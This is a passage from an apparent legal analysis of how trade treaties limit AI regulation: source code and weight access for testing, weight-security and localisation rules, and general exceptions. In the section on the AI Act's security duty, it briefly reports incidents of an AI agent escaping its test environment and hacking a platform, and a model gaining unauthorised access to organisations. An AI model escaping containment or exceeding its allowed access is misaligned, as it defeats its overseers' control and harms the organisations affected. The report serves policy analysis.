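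The reference paper also requires licensing criteria to be objective and transparent, but it contains no necessity test. Negotiators discussed one for years but left it out. A regulator can therefore set a very demanding safety standard if it publishes the standard and applies it impartially.

China has accepted a stricter duty. Bertola lists it among seven members that made extra promises on licensing when they joined the WTO, including that their licensing conditions would not restrict trade more than necessary. A foreign government could use that promise to challenge China's registration system for chatbots in the sectors China has opened, but it could not make the same argument against an identical system in a country that had accepted only the reference paper.

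### Local representatives and local offices

The EU and South Korea require some foreign developers to appoint a local representative. Under an older rule, Sweden requires people who live abroad and want to do business there to register a resident representative, and it listed this duty in the EU's schedule as a limit on national treatment. Sweden evidently thought the duty might otherwise be a breach. But members often list rules just to be safe, so the entry doesn't prove that every such duty is unlawful. Sweden also listed it only for mode 3 (commercial presence), whereas the AI Act's duty applies to developers that serve Europe from abroad under mode 1.

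A panel would look at the duty's effect on competition. Suppose a representative costs $40,000 a year. That is 0.04 percent of sales for a developer selling $100 million locally, but 20 percent for one selling $200,000. A revenue threshold like Korea's exempts small developers, which makes the duty much easier to defend. The government could also cite a footnote to Article XVII, under which members need not compensate suppliers for disadvantages inherent in being foreign. The footnote is only limited help because it covers disadvantages such as distance, while the representative's fee is imposed by the law itself.

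A duty to open an office is much harder to defend. A mode 1 commitment lets suppliers serve customers from abroad. If nobody may offer a model without an office in the country, the number of suppliers operating only from abroad is zero, and a complainant would cite *US – Gambling*. A law that required a subsidiary and did not allow a branch instead would also breach the rule against requiring a particular legal form. To use an exception, the government would have to explain why a representative with authority to receive orders and hand over documents would not be enough. The Korean bill introduced in May is milder because it doesn't require a subsidiary.

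## Treaty clauses that protect source code and algorithms

Under the WTO agreements, a government can usually demand confidential information about a product if it needs it to check the product. Some newer trade treaties restrict such demands through source code clauses, which bar a government from making foreign companies hand over their software's source code (the instructions that programmers write) as a condition of entering its market. Irion (2022) points out in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that a law can breach such a clause even if it treats foreign and domestic companies alike. Equal treatment is therefore no defence under these clauses, although it helps a government in most WTO disputes.

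The first binding clauses date from 2018, and their stated purpose was to stop forced technology transfer. Exporting countries complained that some governments, notably China's, used approval procedures to obtain valuable technology, which might then reach a local competitor. The clauses may also restrict an institute that asks for a model's weights to test the model, even though its aim is different.

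### What the main clauses cover

Clauses that protect source code appear in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which covers a group of Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, and in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). The EU has similar clauses in its agreements with the UK, Singapore and India, and the United States has put new ones into its Agreements on Reciprocal Trade.

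| Clause | What a government may not demand | Who may still ask for access, and when |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, except software for critical infrastructure; no mention of algorithms | No exception for regulators, except in patent matters |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in it | Regulators and courts, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |
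| EU–UK, Article 207 | Source code of any software; no mention of algorithms | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting "public safety with regard to users online" |
| EU–Singapore digital trade agreement | Source code of software | Public authorities, under carve-outs |
| EU–India, Article 9.9 | Source code of any software, including software inside products | Authorities, for investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement or court cases; also to remedy competition problems |
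| US–Indonesia, Article 3.4 | A "particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" | Regulators and courts, on the same terms as in the USMCA, but only for source code and algorithms expressed in it |

The CPTPP clause has the oldest wording and restricts regulators the most. It lets them require a company to change its code to comply with the law, but gives them no right to see the code. The clause covers only mass-market software, which includes a chatbot with millions of subscribers but may not include a model that a developer has adapted for one bank.

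The EU–UK clause, which Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* reprints, is also broader because it forbids any requirement to give access to code, including one that arises long after a model's release. Most of the other clauses forbid such requirements only as a condition of import, sale, use or doing business.

In *Digital Trade Agreements*, a paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) accepts that, for Singapore, the carve-outs allow public authorities access in theory, but doubts that they will protect regulators in practice.

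The EU and India released the text of their trade agreement in February 2026. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) compares it with India's agreement with the UK. A footnote in the UK agreement extends protection to an algorithm embedded in source code, but not to the same algorithm described in another form, such as documentation. The EU–India text has no such footnote, and Kushe warns that companies could claim protection for their software's logic in any form. That claim would be weak, because a clause about source code doesn't naturally cover a written description.

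The Indonesian clause is the broadest. It binds only Indonesia and protects only "U.S. persons". Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan have accepted nearly the same prohibition, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) by CCIA, an American technology industry association. Malaysia's version has more exceptions, including one for software used in critical infrastructure. The presidents of the United States and Indonesia signed their agreement on 19 February 2026, according to Khalisha's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty media control* (2026). The agreement is probably not yet in force, since Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called it "proposed" in October.

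The Agreement on Electronic Commerce that 67 WTO members have adopted has no source code clause. The EU, Japan, the United States and several others wanted one, but China and some developing countries opposed it. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American support for such clauses, saying it needed room to regulate AI and other digital technologies (Jones, Collins and colleagues, *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, University of Oxford policy brief, 2024). The second Trump administration has returned to these clauses in its bilateral deals.

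### Whose software the clauses protect

A source code clause protects only software that belongs to a person or company from another country in the same treaty. The United States could complain under the USMCA if Canada demanded an American developer's code, but it has no binding source code clause with the EU and could not use the one in the EU–UK agreement. CCIA classes the 2025 US–EU framework as a preliminary text for future negotiations.

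The result could depend on which company in a corporate group owns the software. If an American company's British subsidiary owned it and did real business in Britain, the UK might be able to complain to the EU on the subsidiary's behalf. A regulator therefore needs to know which company in the group owns a model, as well as where the group has its headquarters.

Chinese developers have little of this protection. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, the large Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China, has no source code clause. China's government would have to rely on the WTO agreements if another country demanded the weights of a Chinese model.

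### Whether weights are source code, an algorithm or proprietary knowledge

No trade panel appears to have interpreted these clauses, and they don't mention model weights. A very small program shows why it is hard to tell whether they cover weights. Its source code tells the computer to multiply the input by *w* and add *b*. A separate file sets *w* to 3 and *b* to 2. If the user enters 4, the program returns 14. A powerful AI model works in a broadly similar way, but its file contains an enormous number of values, called weights, which come from training rather than from a programmer.

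Source code ordinarily means text in a programming language, which people can read and a computer converts into a form it can run, known as object code. Weights don't fit that description well, because nobody writes them and reading them tells a person almost nothing about what the model does. They have more in common with object code, which the clauses don't mention.

Irion argues for a wider meaning of "source code" that doesn't require a human author or readable text, because programs can now generate source code and programmers can write it with diagrams. Jones and colleagues add that computer scientists have no settled definition, and that some use "code" for machine learning models too. They think the term might even cover training data. Their reading shows how uncertain the clauses are, but it is too broad, because a collection of web pages is not a set of instructions, even if a developer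 uses it to train a model.

A complainant's better argument would be that the clauses' purpose requires them to cover weights. Treaties must be interpreted in light of their purpose, and these clauses exist to stop governments from extracting valuable technology. A powerful model's weights are usually worth far more than the code that runs them, so a clause that protected only a few thousand lines of code would miss most of what a competitor would want to steal. Still, purpose can't replace the treaty's wording, and a panel would probably hold that weights are not source code.

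The USMCA also protects algorithms, meaning a "defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or getting a result. The complainant could argue that the weights are part of the algorithm, because multiplying by *w* doesn't produce a result until somebody supplies the value of *w*. But the clause covers only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the values are in a different file. The regulating government would have the stronger argument here too, though less clearly than on source code.

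The *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) covers model weights much more clearly than the other treaties do. Weights that a developer keeps secret are almost certainly "proprietary knowledge", and perhaps also a "particular technology". But the exception for regulators mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. If weights are merely proprietary knowledge, Indonesia may not demand them as a condition of doing business, even during a specific investigation. An Indonesian regulator would therefore have to argue that weights are source code or an algorithm, which is the opposite of what a regulator would argue under the other treaties.

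### Testing through an interface

An institute can test many of a model's abilities by sending it questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. Irion argues that source code clauses also restrict government access to APIs, because programmers write APIs in source code. Jones and colleagues, who include Irion, consider this a reasonable reading and want future treaties to rule it out.

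The argument is mistaken because using software is different from seeing its code. A customer who sends a question through an API gets an answer and learns nothing about the code behind it. Developers sell this access to millions of people and don't consider it disclosure of their source code. An institute that asks for the same access, or even for a version of the model without its safety filters, doesn't receive any code either. A demand for the code of the API itself would be different.

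The Indonesian clause is harder to interpret because it covers "access to a particular technology". It probably protects the know-how behind a product and leaves governments free to test the product itself. The phrase that follows, "other proprietary knowledge", implies that the earlier items in the list are also forms of knowledge. Read literally, the clause could include any use of a model, which would prevent Indonesia from testing any American product before sale.

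Source code clauses therefore favour testing through an interface, which is often weaker. Jones and colleagues note that outside auditors can assess a system more thoroughly with access to its internal workings, and that a poor audit can give the public false confidence.

### Testing with the weights

If weights are not source code, a request for them doesn't breach the CPTPP or the EU clauses. But the institute also needs software to run the model, and the developer's own software may be the only kind that works. Demanding the source code of that software would trigger those clauses. The institute should instead ask for the software already compiled into object code, which it can run without reading.

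Alternatively, the institute could run its tests on the developer's computers. This reduces the risk of theft, but it doesn't necessarily avoid the clauses, which forbid requiring "access" as well as "transfer". If weights are protected, letting testers read them is access even if no copy leaves the developer's computers. The government would have a better case if testers could retrain the model and see its answers without being able to view or copy the weights.

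### Whether a "specific" inspection can be routine

The USMCA and the reciprocal trade agreements let a regulator obtain source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination". The example statute requires a test of every powerful model before release. If the institute needs protected material for such tests, the outcome of a case could depend on whether they count as "specific".

A government could argue that each test is a specific examination of a specific model. Inspections don't usually depend on suspicion, and a health inspector can visit a restaurant that nobody has complained about. If regulators always needed evidence of wrongdoing first, the words "inspection" and "examination" would add little to "investigation".

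The case for reading the exception narrowly is stronger. The clause forbids governments from demanding code as a condition of sale, and a government that made such a demand would normally say it wanted to inspect the code. If the exception allowed checks on every product, it would cover most of what the clause forbids. The exception also lets a regulator require a company to "preserve and make available" its code, which sounds like an order to keep evidence for a particular case. Irion reads the American clauses as allowing access only case by case, after a product is on the market. Kushe likewise reads the EU–India exceptions as reactive, although those exceptions also cover inspections and examinations.

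Later treaties suggest that negotiators saw the problem. The UK's agreement with Ukraine lets authorities require source code "in furtherance of" an investigation, inspection or examination, without the word "specific", and gives the same right to designated conformity assessment bodies. Jones and colleagues conclude that this text allows checks before a product is sold. The agreement shows how governments can write a clause that permits routine testing, though it doesn't control the meaning of the USMCA.

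A panel would probably accept a rule that falls between full routine access to source code and access only after harm. Suppose the institute tests twelve models through an interface. Ten give clear results, but two refuse so many questions that testers can't tell whether the models lack dangerous knowledge or are withholding it. If the regulator then demands source code for those two models and gives its reasons, it can make a good case that it is conducting two specific examinations. Its case would be much weaker if it required all twelve developers to submit their code.

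The exception also depends on who requests access. The USMCA refers to a "regulatory body or judicial authority", so a national AI institute that only runs tests may not qualify. Jones and colleagues find a similar gap for public bodies that don't regulate, and for consumer groups and workers' representatives who want to check a system before it is used. In the example statute, the licensing regulator should make the request and appoint the institute to act on its behalf.

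### The example statute and Article 92 of the AI Act

For requirement 1 of the example statute, the evaluation before release, the result depends on what the institute asks for and which clause applies.

| What every developer must provide | CPTPP and EU–UK | USMCA | US–Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers through an interface | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| Weights, with software in object code | Probably no breach | Unsettled, but probably no breach | Probably a breach |
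| Source code | Breach unless an exception applies | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |

A country that breaches one of these clauses may still be able to justify its requirement under an exception. The CPTPP, the USMCA and the EU–UK agreement have general and security exceptions similar to the WTO's. The EU–UK clause confirms that its exceptions can cover certification procedures, which implies that a certifier's routine demand for source code would otherwise breach it. The main text of the Indonesian agreement has no general exceptions for aims such as protecting health, so Indonesia would have fewer defences.

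Article 92 of the EU's AI Act is easier to defend than requirement 1, even though it expressly mentions source code, because the AI Office needs a reason to examine each model. According to the European Commission, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the AI Office may first discuss the provider's own tests and safeguards with it in a "structured dialogue". This process resembles the specific examination that the American clauses allow.

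The EU–UK clause, the one most likely to matter for a British-owned model, words its exception for regulators differently, covering laws on "public safety with regard to users online". A chatbot that encourages its users to harm themselves clearly raises that concern, but a model that helps one user make a biological weapon mostly endangers people who have never used it. The EU would say that public safety includes them, while the UK could reply that "with regard to users online" must limit the exception somehow. If the exception did not apply, the EU would need to rely on the general exceptions.

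The exception also requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July requires outside experts who evaluate models to commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss those who fail to protect the information. A developer's government might object that the Commission can have the developer's logging switched off, which would leave the developer unable to tell whether an evaluator had copied its weights. The Commission could meet this objection by keeping its own secure record of what evaluators do.

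### How the EU–UK clause changed the AI Act

The best evidence that these clauses affect AI regulation comes from the European Commission's internal documents. Bertuzzi (2023) reported in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, an article for the news site Euractiv, that Irion had obtained them through a freedom of information request.

In a note dated 9 April 2021, the Commission's trade department thanked the digital policy department for changing the draft Act's rules on technical documentation, and asked for more changes so that the Act would match the EU–UK agreement. The draft gave outside assessors "full" access to source code, according to a Euractiv passage quoted in Most Favoured Nation. Trade officials wanted to delete "full" and allow access only for assessing whether a high-risk system complied. They also wanted a similar deletion in the powers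 of market surveillance authorities, and asked to bind both groups to confidentiality. The draft that the Commission published later that month included all the requested changes.

The EU–UK agreement had applied provisionally since January and did not enter into force until May. No government had complained, and British companies had not lost any sales. The clause influenced the law because officials checked the draft against it before anyone outside the Commission could object.

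But the effect on the text was modest. Jones and colleagues write that the EU "had to reduce the scope of its regulatory ambitions", but authorities kept access to source code for the purpose that required it. The EU might also have added a confidentiality duty anyway. Legislators still gave the AI Office access to the source code of general-purpose models later, and the Commission added weights in 2026. The episode shows that a source code clause can narrow a draft law, but it gives little reason to think that one would have prevented the AI Act's evaluations.

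### Critics and defenders of the clauses

Irion's broader criticism is that the clauses add protection for software that other laws already protect. Copyright covers computer programs under a WTO agreement on intellectual property, and source code can also be a trade secret. A clause meant to stop governments from taking technology also restricts governments that want to audit it. Irion cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which researchers examined the cars' software and found the code responsible for cheating in tests. That example supports access to code during an investigation, which most of the clauses allow. It supports routine access before sale less strongly, and reading a model's weights would rarely reveal a problem so directly.

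Jones and colleagues also question whether the clauses achieve their purpose, because the governments that exporters accused of forcing technology transfer have not signed them, and a company can't normally invoke them itself. They would prefer to remove the clauses and strengthen the treaties' protection of trade secrets. If governments keep the clauses, the brief recommends a narrow definition of source code and a broader exception for regulation. It also reports that New Zealand has stopped negotiating such clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in algorithms.

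Technology companies reply that trade secret law often comes too late, because a company can sue someone who misuses its secret but can't make the secret confidential again. Officials may leak code or pass it to a local competitor, and the risk grows with each government that holds a copy. CCIA lists source code disclosure among the main barriers to digital trade and presents the new American agreements as a possible template for later ones.

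The companies' argument is stronger for weights than for ordinary code. Someone who steals a model's weights can start using the model almost at once, while a thief with source code may need skilled engineers to make a product from it. But the risk comes mainly from making and storing copies, so also restricting secure testing on the developer's own computers does little to reduce it. Jones and colleagues note that developers have another reason to resist close inspection, which is that a bad result could damage their reputation.

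### Model weights in the USMCA review

The USMCA's scheduled review in 2026 gave companies a chance to seek wider protection. On 22 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky, both Democrats, wrote to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer that large technology companies were lobbying for the agreement to bar governments from requesting information about how model weights operate. They asked Greer to reject the proposal and remove the existing protection for source code. Their description of the proposal came from Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes such clauses, so the companies might describe it differently.

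The lobbying suggests that companies don't regard the current clause as clear protection for weights, though a panel would give that little legal significance. A ban like the one described in the letter would go well beyond protecting weights and could prevent a regulator from asking a developer to explain its own test results, even if the regulator never sought a copy of the model. The existing clause binds the United States as well as Canada and Mexico, so a wider one could also restrict American regulators.

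The review has not produced such a ban. On 1 July the United States refused to extend the agreement in its current form (Digital Journal, *US refuses to extend North America trade pact in current form*, 2026). The pact stays in force while the three governments negotiate (Law360, *US Not Renewing USMCA, But Deal Still In Force For Now*) and expires in 2036 unless they renew it (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026). American trade officials began seeking public comments for the next annual review in October (Neuffer, *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*, 2026). The governments have announced no new digital chapter, so Article 19.16 still covers source code and algorithms without mentioning weights.

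## Weight-security mandates and rules on what happens abroad

The third requirement in the example statute makes developers protect model weights to a fixed standard wherever they store them, and admit inspectors. Much of what it regulates happens in other countries, on servers that local customers never see. The closest existing rule is the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

### What the AI Act requires

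Article 55 requires "adequate" protection but doesn't define it. In the Act's preamble, Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Under Recital 114, the duty applies whether a developer supplies the model on its own or inside another product. The duty can therefore affect trade in both goods and services.

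The detailed requirements are in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A developer that signs must first say which attackers it intends to keep out, including criminals and its own staff. It must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security. It must also restrict entry to its data centres, run background checks on people who could reach the weights, and review who has access at least every six months.

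Under the code, developers may keep the weights in any country, and they may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim if they explain the change to the AI Office. The code exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The security duties also end when a developer publishes a model's weights, so the code, unlike the example statute, doesn't shut out open-weight models.

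Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the AI Office asked about cybersecurity in its first formal requests for information, in August. The requests followed incidents in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing out of the AI Office's reach. If they are right, the duty to protect weights may also be weaker before release, although the code applies to a model's "entire" lifecycle. The example statute has a similar gap because it covers only models that developers offer in the country, and a thief could take the weights months before the developer applies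 for a licence.

### A rule that leaves the product unchanged

Suppose two developers sell equally good servers with equally capable models installed. One guards its own copy of the weights well, while the other keeps its copy on a poorly protected network. Only the first meets requirement 3. Trade lawyers call such a requirement a rule on "processes and production methods" because it concerns how a company makes or handles a product rather than what the product is like.

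The TBT Agreement's definition of a technical regulation covers product characteristics "or their related processes and production methods". Its predecessor, the GATT Standards Code, covered only product specifications such as quality and performance, not production methods, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. The TBT Agreement's negotiators therefore chose to include some production methods, but the word "related" implies that they didn't include all.

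On a narrow reading, a method is "related" only if it affects the product's characteristics. A rule on sterile conditions in a vaccine factory qualifies, because dirt in the factory can end up in the vaccine. On a wider reading, any method used to make the product counts. According to the WTO's summary of *EC – Seal Products*, the Appellate Body left this question open. The narrow reading fits the text better, because "their" refers to the product's characteristics.

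On that reading, a rule against stealing weights falls outside the TBT Agreement, because theft doesn't alter the copy a buyer receives and guarding a file isn't really a way of producing it. Rules against tampering may be covered, because an intruder who alters the weights before the developer ships the model changes what every buyer gets. The EU's code also requires developers to check their training data for signs of tampering, which can affect how the model behaves. A panel might therefore apply the TBT Agreement only to the anti-tampering parts of a security standard.

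The complainant could argue that being "securely stored" is itself a characteristic of the model. The panel in Malaysia's palm oil case offers some support, since it treated being "renewable" as a characteristic of a fuel. But Du's *What is a “Technical Regulation” in the TBT Agreement?* reports the objection that if every fact about a product's origin counted as a characteristic, the agreement would not have needed to mention related production methods. That objection is convincing for weights, because nobody could tell by examining a model how well its developer guards the original.

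The answer would be different for a label. The TBT Agreement's definition also covers labelling requirements "as they apply to a product, process or production method", and this part doesn't contain the word "related". The American dolphin-safe labelling rules fell under the agreement even though tinned tuna shows no trace of how it was caught. Mandatory rules for a "weights secured" label would probably fall under it too.

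If the TBT Agreement doesn't cover the security standard, it doesn't cover inspections for compliance with that standard either, because its conformity assessment rules apply only to technical regulations and standards. The complainant would then have to rely on GATT. Du writes that GATT puts almost no limits on even-handed product standards, even if they cost foreign suppliers disproportionately more.

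An older view of GATT is less favourable to the government. In the early 1990s, two panels considered American import bans on tuna from countries whose fishing methods killed dolphins. They held that the national treatment article covers only rules about products themselves. A ban based on a production method was therefore an import restriction, which GATT generally forbids even if domestic producers follow the same rule. GATT's members never adopted either report, and critics argue that the article covers all laws "affecting" a product's sale. If a panel followed the older view, the government would need an exception to keep out insecurely stored models.

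This debate hardly matters for hosted models, because GATS also covers rules about how a supplier works. A security standard doesn't limit the number of suppliers, so in a sector the country has opened, the complainant would probably rely on the GATS rule against licensing requirements stricter than needed to ensure the "quality of the service". Guarding the weights doesn't improve the answers customers get, but the government could reply that the same defences often protect the documents and questions customers send.

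### How theft abroad creates a danger at home

The government's main argument is that stolen weights can cross a border within hours. A thief who copies them from a server in Texas can remove the model's safeguards and use it from anywhere to attack a hospital's computers in the example country. The risk to people in that country doesn't depend on where the server was. The government therefore has a stronger link to its own territory than if it objected to working conditions in a foreign factory. The link resembles the one in *US – Shrimp*, where the endangered turtles also swam in American waters.

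Keeping a poorly guarded model off the example country's market doesn't remove the danger, because its weights are as easy to steal as before. France's asbestos ban, by contrast, meant that fewer people in France breathed the fibres. A weight-security rule protects people only if it leads developers to improve their security or stops them from keeping poorly protected copies inside the country.

The size of the market therefore affects how much the rule achieves. If compliance costs a developer $30 million a year, it will probably leave a country where it earns $5 million a year but comply in one where it earns $200 million. A small country could make compliance more likely by adopting the standard in the EU's code, because developers that already meet that standard for Europe would have little more to spend. Adopting it would also make it harder for a complainant to argue that the standard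 is needlessly strict.

The government should copy the code's exemption for models weaker than one already available for download, or a complainant will propose that exemption as a less restrictive alternative. The rule also does little good if the developer sells servers from which any buyer can extract the weights, because a thief could buy one. The case for strict security is strongest for hosted models and sealed devices, where the developer controls every usable copy.

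### Inspectors on foreign soil

Under international law, a government needs another country's consent to send officials to exercise its authority there. The example statute can require a developer to cooperate as a condition of its licence, but a developer can't consent on behalf of the state where its servers are. Switzerland, for example, makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission.

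Inspections abroad are nevertheless common in some industries. American officials inspect foreign drug factories, and the United States can block medicines from a factory that refuses inspection. The host country usually has reason to allow these visits, because its companies want to export. It may be less willing to admit foreign officials to a data centre that also holds its own government's files.

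If the host state refuses entry to inspectors, every developer that keeps weights there fails the requirement, however good its security. The inspection rule then works much like a ban on models from that country, and the developer's government could bring a most-favoured-nation complaint. Russia's dispute with Ukraine over railway inspections shows the value of evidence about each supplier. A regulator would be safer if it offered another way to prove compliance when the host state refuses.

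The AI Act doesn't rely on site visits. The powers the European Commission lists for the AI Office don't include searching a data centre abroad, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over advanced AI. Evaluators can ask for access to the hosting infrastructure, but they can use much of that access remotely.

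Independent security reviews are the obvious alternative to official inspections. The code expects developers to commission them regularly if their own expertise is inadequate, and to give the AI Office any reports that confidentiality duties allow them to share. A reviewer paid by the developer may have a reason to be lenient, but a government could address this by approving the reviewers and choosing which one visits each site. It would also have to protect the reports, since a thief could use a detailed list of a data centre's weaknesses.

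### Clauses on where data is kept and how it moves

A government might prefer to require that the weights be kept on its own territory, where its inspectors need nobody's permission. Many digital trade agreements prohibit such a requirement. Burri (2025) describes the main versions of this prohibition in *Human Rights Implications of Digital Trade Law*.

Article 14.13 of the CPTPP bars a government from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. It makes an exception for measures that serve a "legitimate public policy objective", as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily, aren't a disguised restriction on trade, and restrict trade no more than the objective requires. Unlike the WTO's general exceptions, the article doesn't limit objectives to a fixed list, so preventing the theft of dangerous models would almost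 certainly count as one. The government would still have to explain why good security abroad isn't enough.

The USMCA's ban on requiring local servers, in Article 19.12, has no public policy exception of its own. A government that imposed such a requirement would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions or its security exception, which are harder to satisfy or more politically sensitive. The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore gives regulators more room. It has a public policy exception, with a footnote that lists "cybersecurity" and "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as legitimate aims.

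The EU–UK agreement prohibits a less obvious form of the same demand. Under Article 201, neither side may require companies to use computing facilities that it has certified or approved in its own territory. A rule that lets developers keep weights in any country, but only with cloud companies certified by a domestic office, could therefore breach the agreement.

Separate clauses in the CPTPP and the USMCA require governments to let companies transfer information across borders for their business, with public policy exceptions. Weights are information, so a ban on taking them out of the country would have to qualify for an exception. A USMCA footnote makes this harder by ruling out measures that treat transfers differently only because they cross a border, if the difference puts the other country's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. An encryption requirement would probably fail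 this test if it covered only weights going abroad, but would probably pass if it applied equally to transfers between domestic data centres.

The new American agreements are looser. Eight of the ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade promise free transfer of data across "trusted borders", according to CCIA. A government could argue that a country with poor security isn't trusted. Indonesia also agreed not to require companies to process data in Indonesia, "particularly in the financial space", provided its authorities have complete and continuing access to the data abroad. That promise appears in an article on payment networks, so Indonesia could argue that it doesn't cover model weights.

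### Two ways to write the same mandate

Suppose the legislature has two drafts of requirement 3.

- **Draft A:** The developer must store the weights of every licensed model on servers in this country.
- **Draft B:** Wherever the developer stores the weights, it must protect them well enough that a criminal group with ten skilled hackers and $1 million could not steal them.

| Treaty term | Draft A | Draft B |
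|---|---|---|
| CPTPP ban on requiring local servers | Breach unless the public policy exception applies | No breach |
| USMCA ban on requiring local servers | Breach unless a general or security exception applies | No breach |
| Data flow clauses | Breach if copies may not leave, unless an exception applies | Probably no breach |
| GATS market access for cross-border supply, if fully promised | Breach if developers may not run the model from abroad | Probably no breach |

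Draft A is also poor security policy. If it requires developers to keep one copy of the weights in the country, it adds another place where someone could steal them and does not protect the copies elsewhere. If it forbids developers from keeping copies anywhere else, they would have to serve the whole world from that country, and no developer could comply if two countries adopted the rule.

The government could argue that it can supervise security properly only at home. Under the CPTPP, the complainant would answer that Draft B with independent reviews is a less restrictive way to achieve the same protection. The government would have a stronger reply if the host state had refused all outside checks. It could then require the developer to move the weights to any country that allows checks, not necessarily its own.

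A government has more freedom as a customer. The CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, or to information a company holds on the government's behalf. The example country could require local storage for a model its defence ministry buys, without applying the same rule to models offered to the public.

### Encryption keys and particular algorithms

Draft B avoids naming any security technology, which matters because some treaties protect companies' choice of encryption. Article 21 of the 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan bars both governments from requiring companies to disclose proprietary information about the cryptography in commercial goods, or to use a particular algorithm, as a condition of market entry. Burri describes the clause as a response to practices in several countries, especially China. A similar clause in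 the CPTPP's chapter on technical barriers gives a private key as an example of protected information.

The EU code requires "at least 256-bit security" but lets the developer choose the algorithm. A rule that every server sold in the country must use a cipher designed by the national standards agency would breach trade law. If someone found a weakness in that cipher, developers would also have to wait for the government to change the law before they could replace it.

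An inspector checking the encryption shouldn't ask for the keys. Asking for them would probably breach the clauses if the keys protect a good that the clauses cover, and anyone who stole the keys from the regulator could unlock the weights. The inspector could instead watch the developer show that a copied file is unreadable without the keys. The clauses protect goods, so they may not help a developer that sells only hosted access and uses encryption on its own servers.

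### Equal treatment for digital products

Article 14.4 of the CPTPP requires governments to treat digital products from other member countries no worse than like digital products from anywhere, including their own. The treaty defines a digital product as a computer program, text, video or other item that is "digitally encoded, produced for commercial sale or distribution" and suitable for electronic transmission. Under a footnote, this definition does not determine whether trade in such products is trade in goods or services. A country whose companies sell model weights as downloads could therefore bring a complaint without first settling that question.

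The clause also applies even if a country hasn't opened the relevant service sector under GATS. But it is unclear whether the clause covers hosted models, since customers use them without receiving the program. It also might not cover a free open-weight model if the developer doesn't distribute it commercially.

A security standard that applies equally to every developer is unlikely to breach this duty, but the way the regulator checks compliance could. Suppose the regulator automatically accepts weights kept with a local cloud company but takes four months to review foreign sites. If the domestic developer uses the local company and foreign developers store their weights abroad, the rule delays foreign models even though it never mentions nationality. The regulator could avoid this by approving equally secure foreign sites just as quickly.

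The duty is common in American agreements but absent from the EU's, according to Burri. All ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade contain a version of it that protects American digital products, and all except Bangladesh's also cover digital services. CCIA quotes a footnote in Malaysia's agreement confirming that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest". Malaysia could use the footnote to help defend a security standard, but it doesn't say that a public interest justifies discrimination.

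## Exceptions for protecting life, health and public order

A measure that breaches GATT or GATS is still lawful if it falls under one of the general exceptions in GATT Article XX or GATS Article XIV, respectively. The CPTPP and the USMCA incorporate the main GATS exceptions into their digital trade chapters, so a government accused of demanding source code would use much the same defence under those agreements as in a WTO case.

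The defence has three steps. First, the government must show that its measure pursues a listed aim. Second, it must show that the measure is connected closely enough to that aim, which for most aims means that the measure is "necessary". Third, it must satisfy the chapeau, the opening paragraph of the exceptions. The chapeau forbids applying a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade.

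The government has the burden of proof at all three steps. The TBT Agreement, by contrast, has no exceptions article and puts the burden mainly on the complainant. A government that loses under the TBT Agreement generally can't use GATT's exceptions as a second defence.

The exceptions have mattered more since 2014, when the Appellate Body ruled on the EU's ban on seal products. It held that under GATT, a regulator's reasons don't count when a panel decides whether a measure treats imports worse, and it later held the same under GATS. *Sealing the Deal*, a commentary by three scholars for the American Society of International Law, warns that this could make a great many ordinary safety rules unlawful unless an exception applies. An AI regulator should therefore prepare a defence under the exceptions even for a rule that looks neutral.

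### Which aims count

| Aim | GATT | GATS |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting human, animal or plant life or health | Article XX(b) | Article XIV(b) |
| Protecting public morals | Article XX(a) | Article XIV(a) |
| Maintaining public order | Not listed | Article XIV(a) |
| Securing compliance with other laws that respect WTO rules | Article XX(d) | Article XIV(c) |

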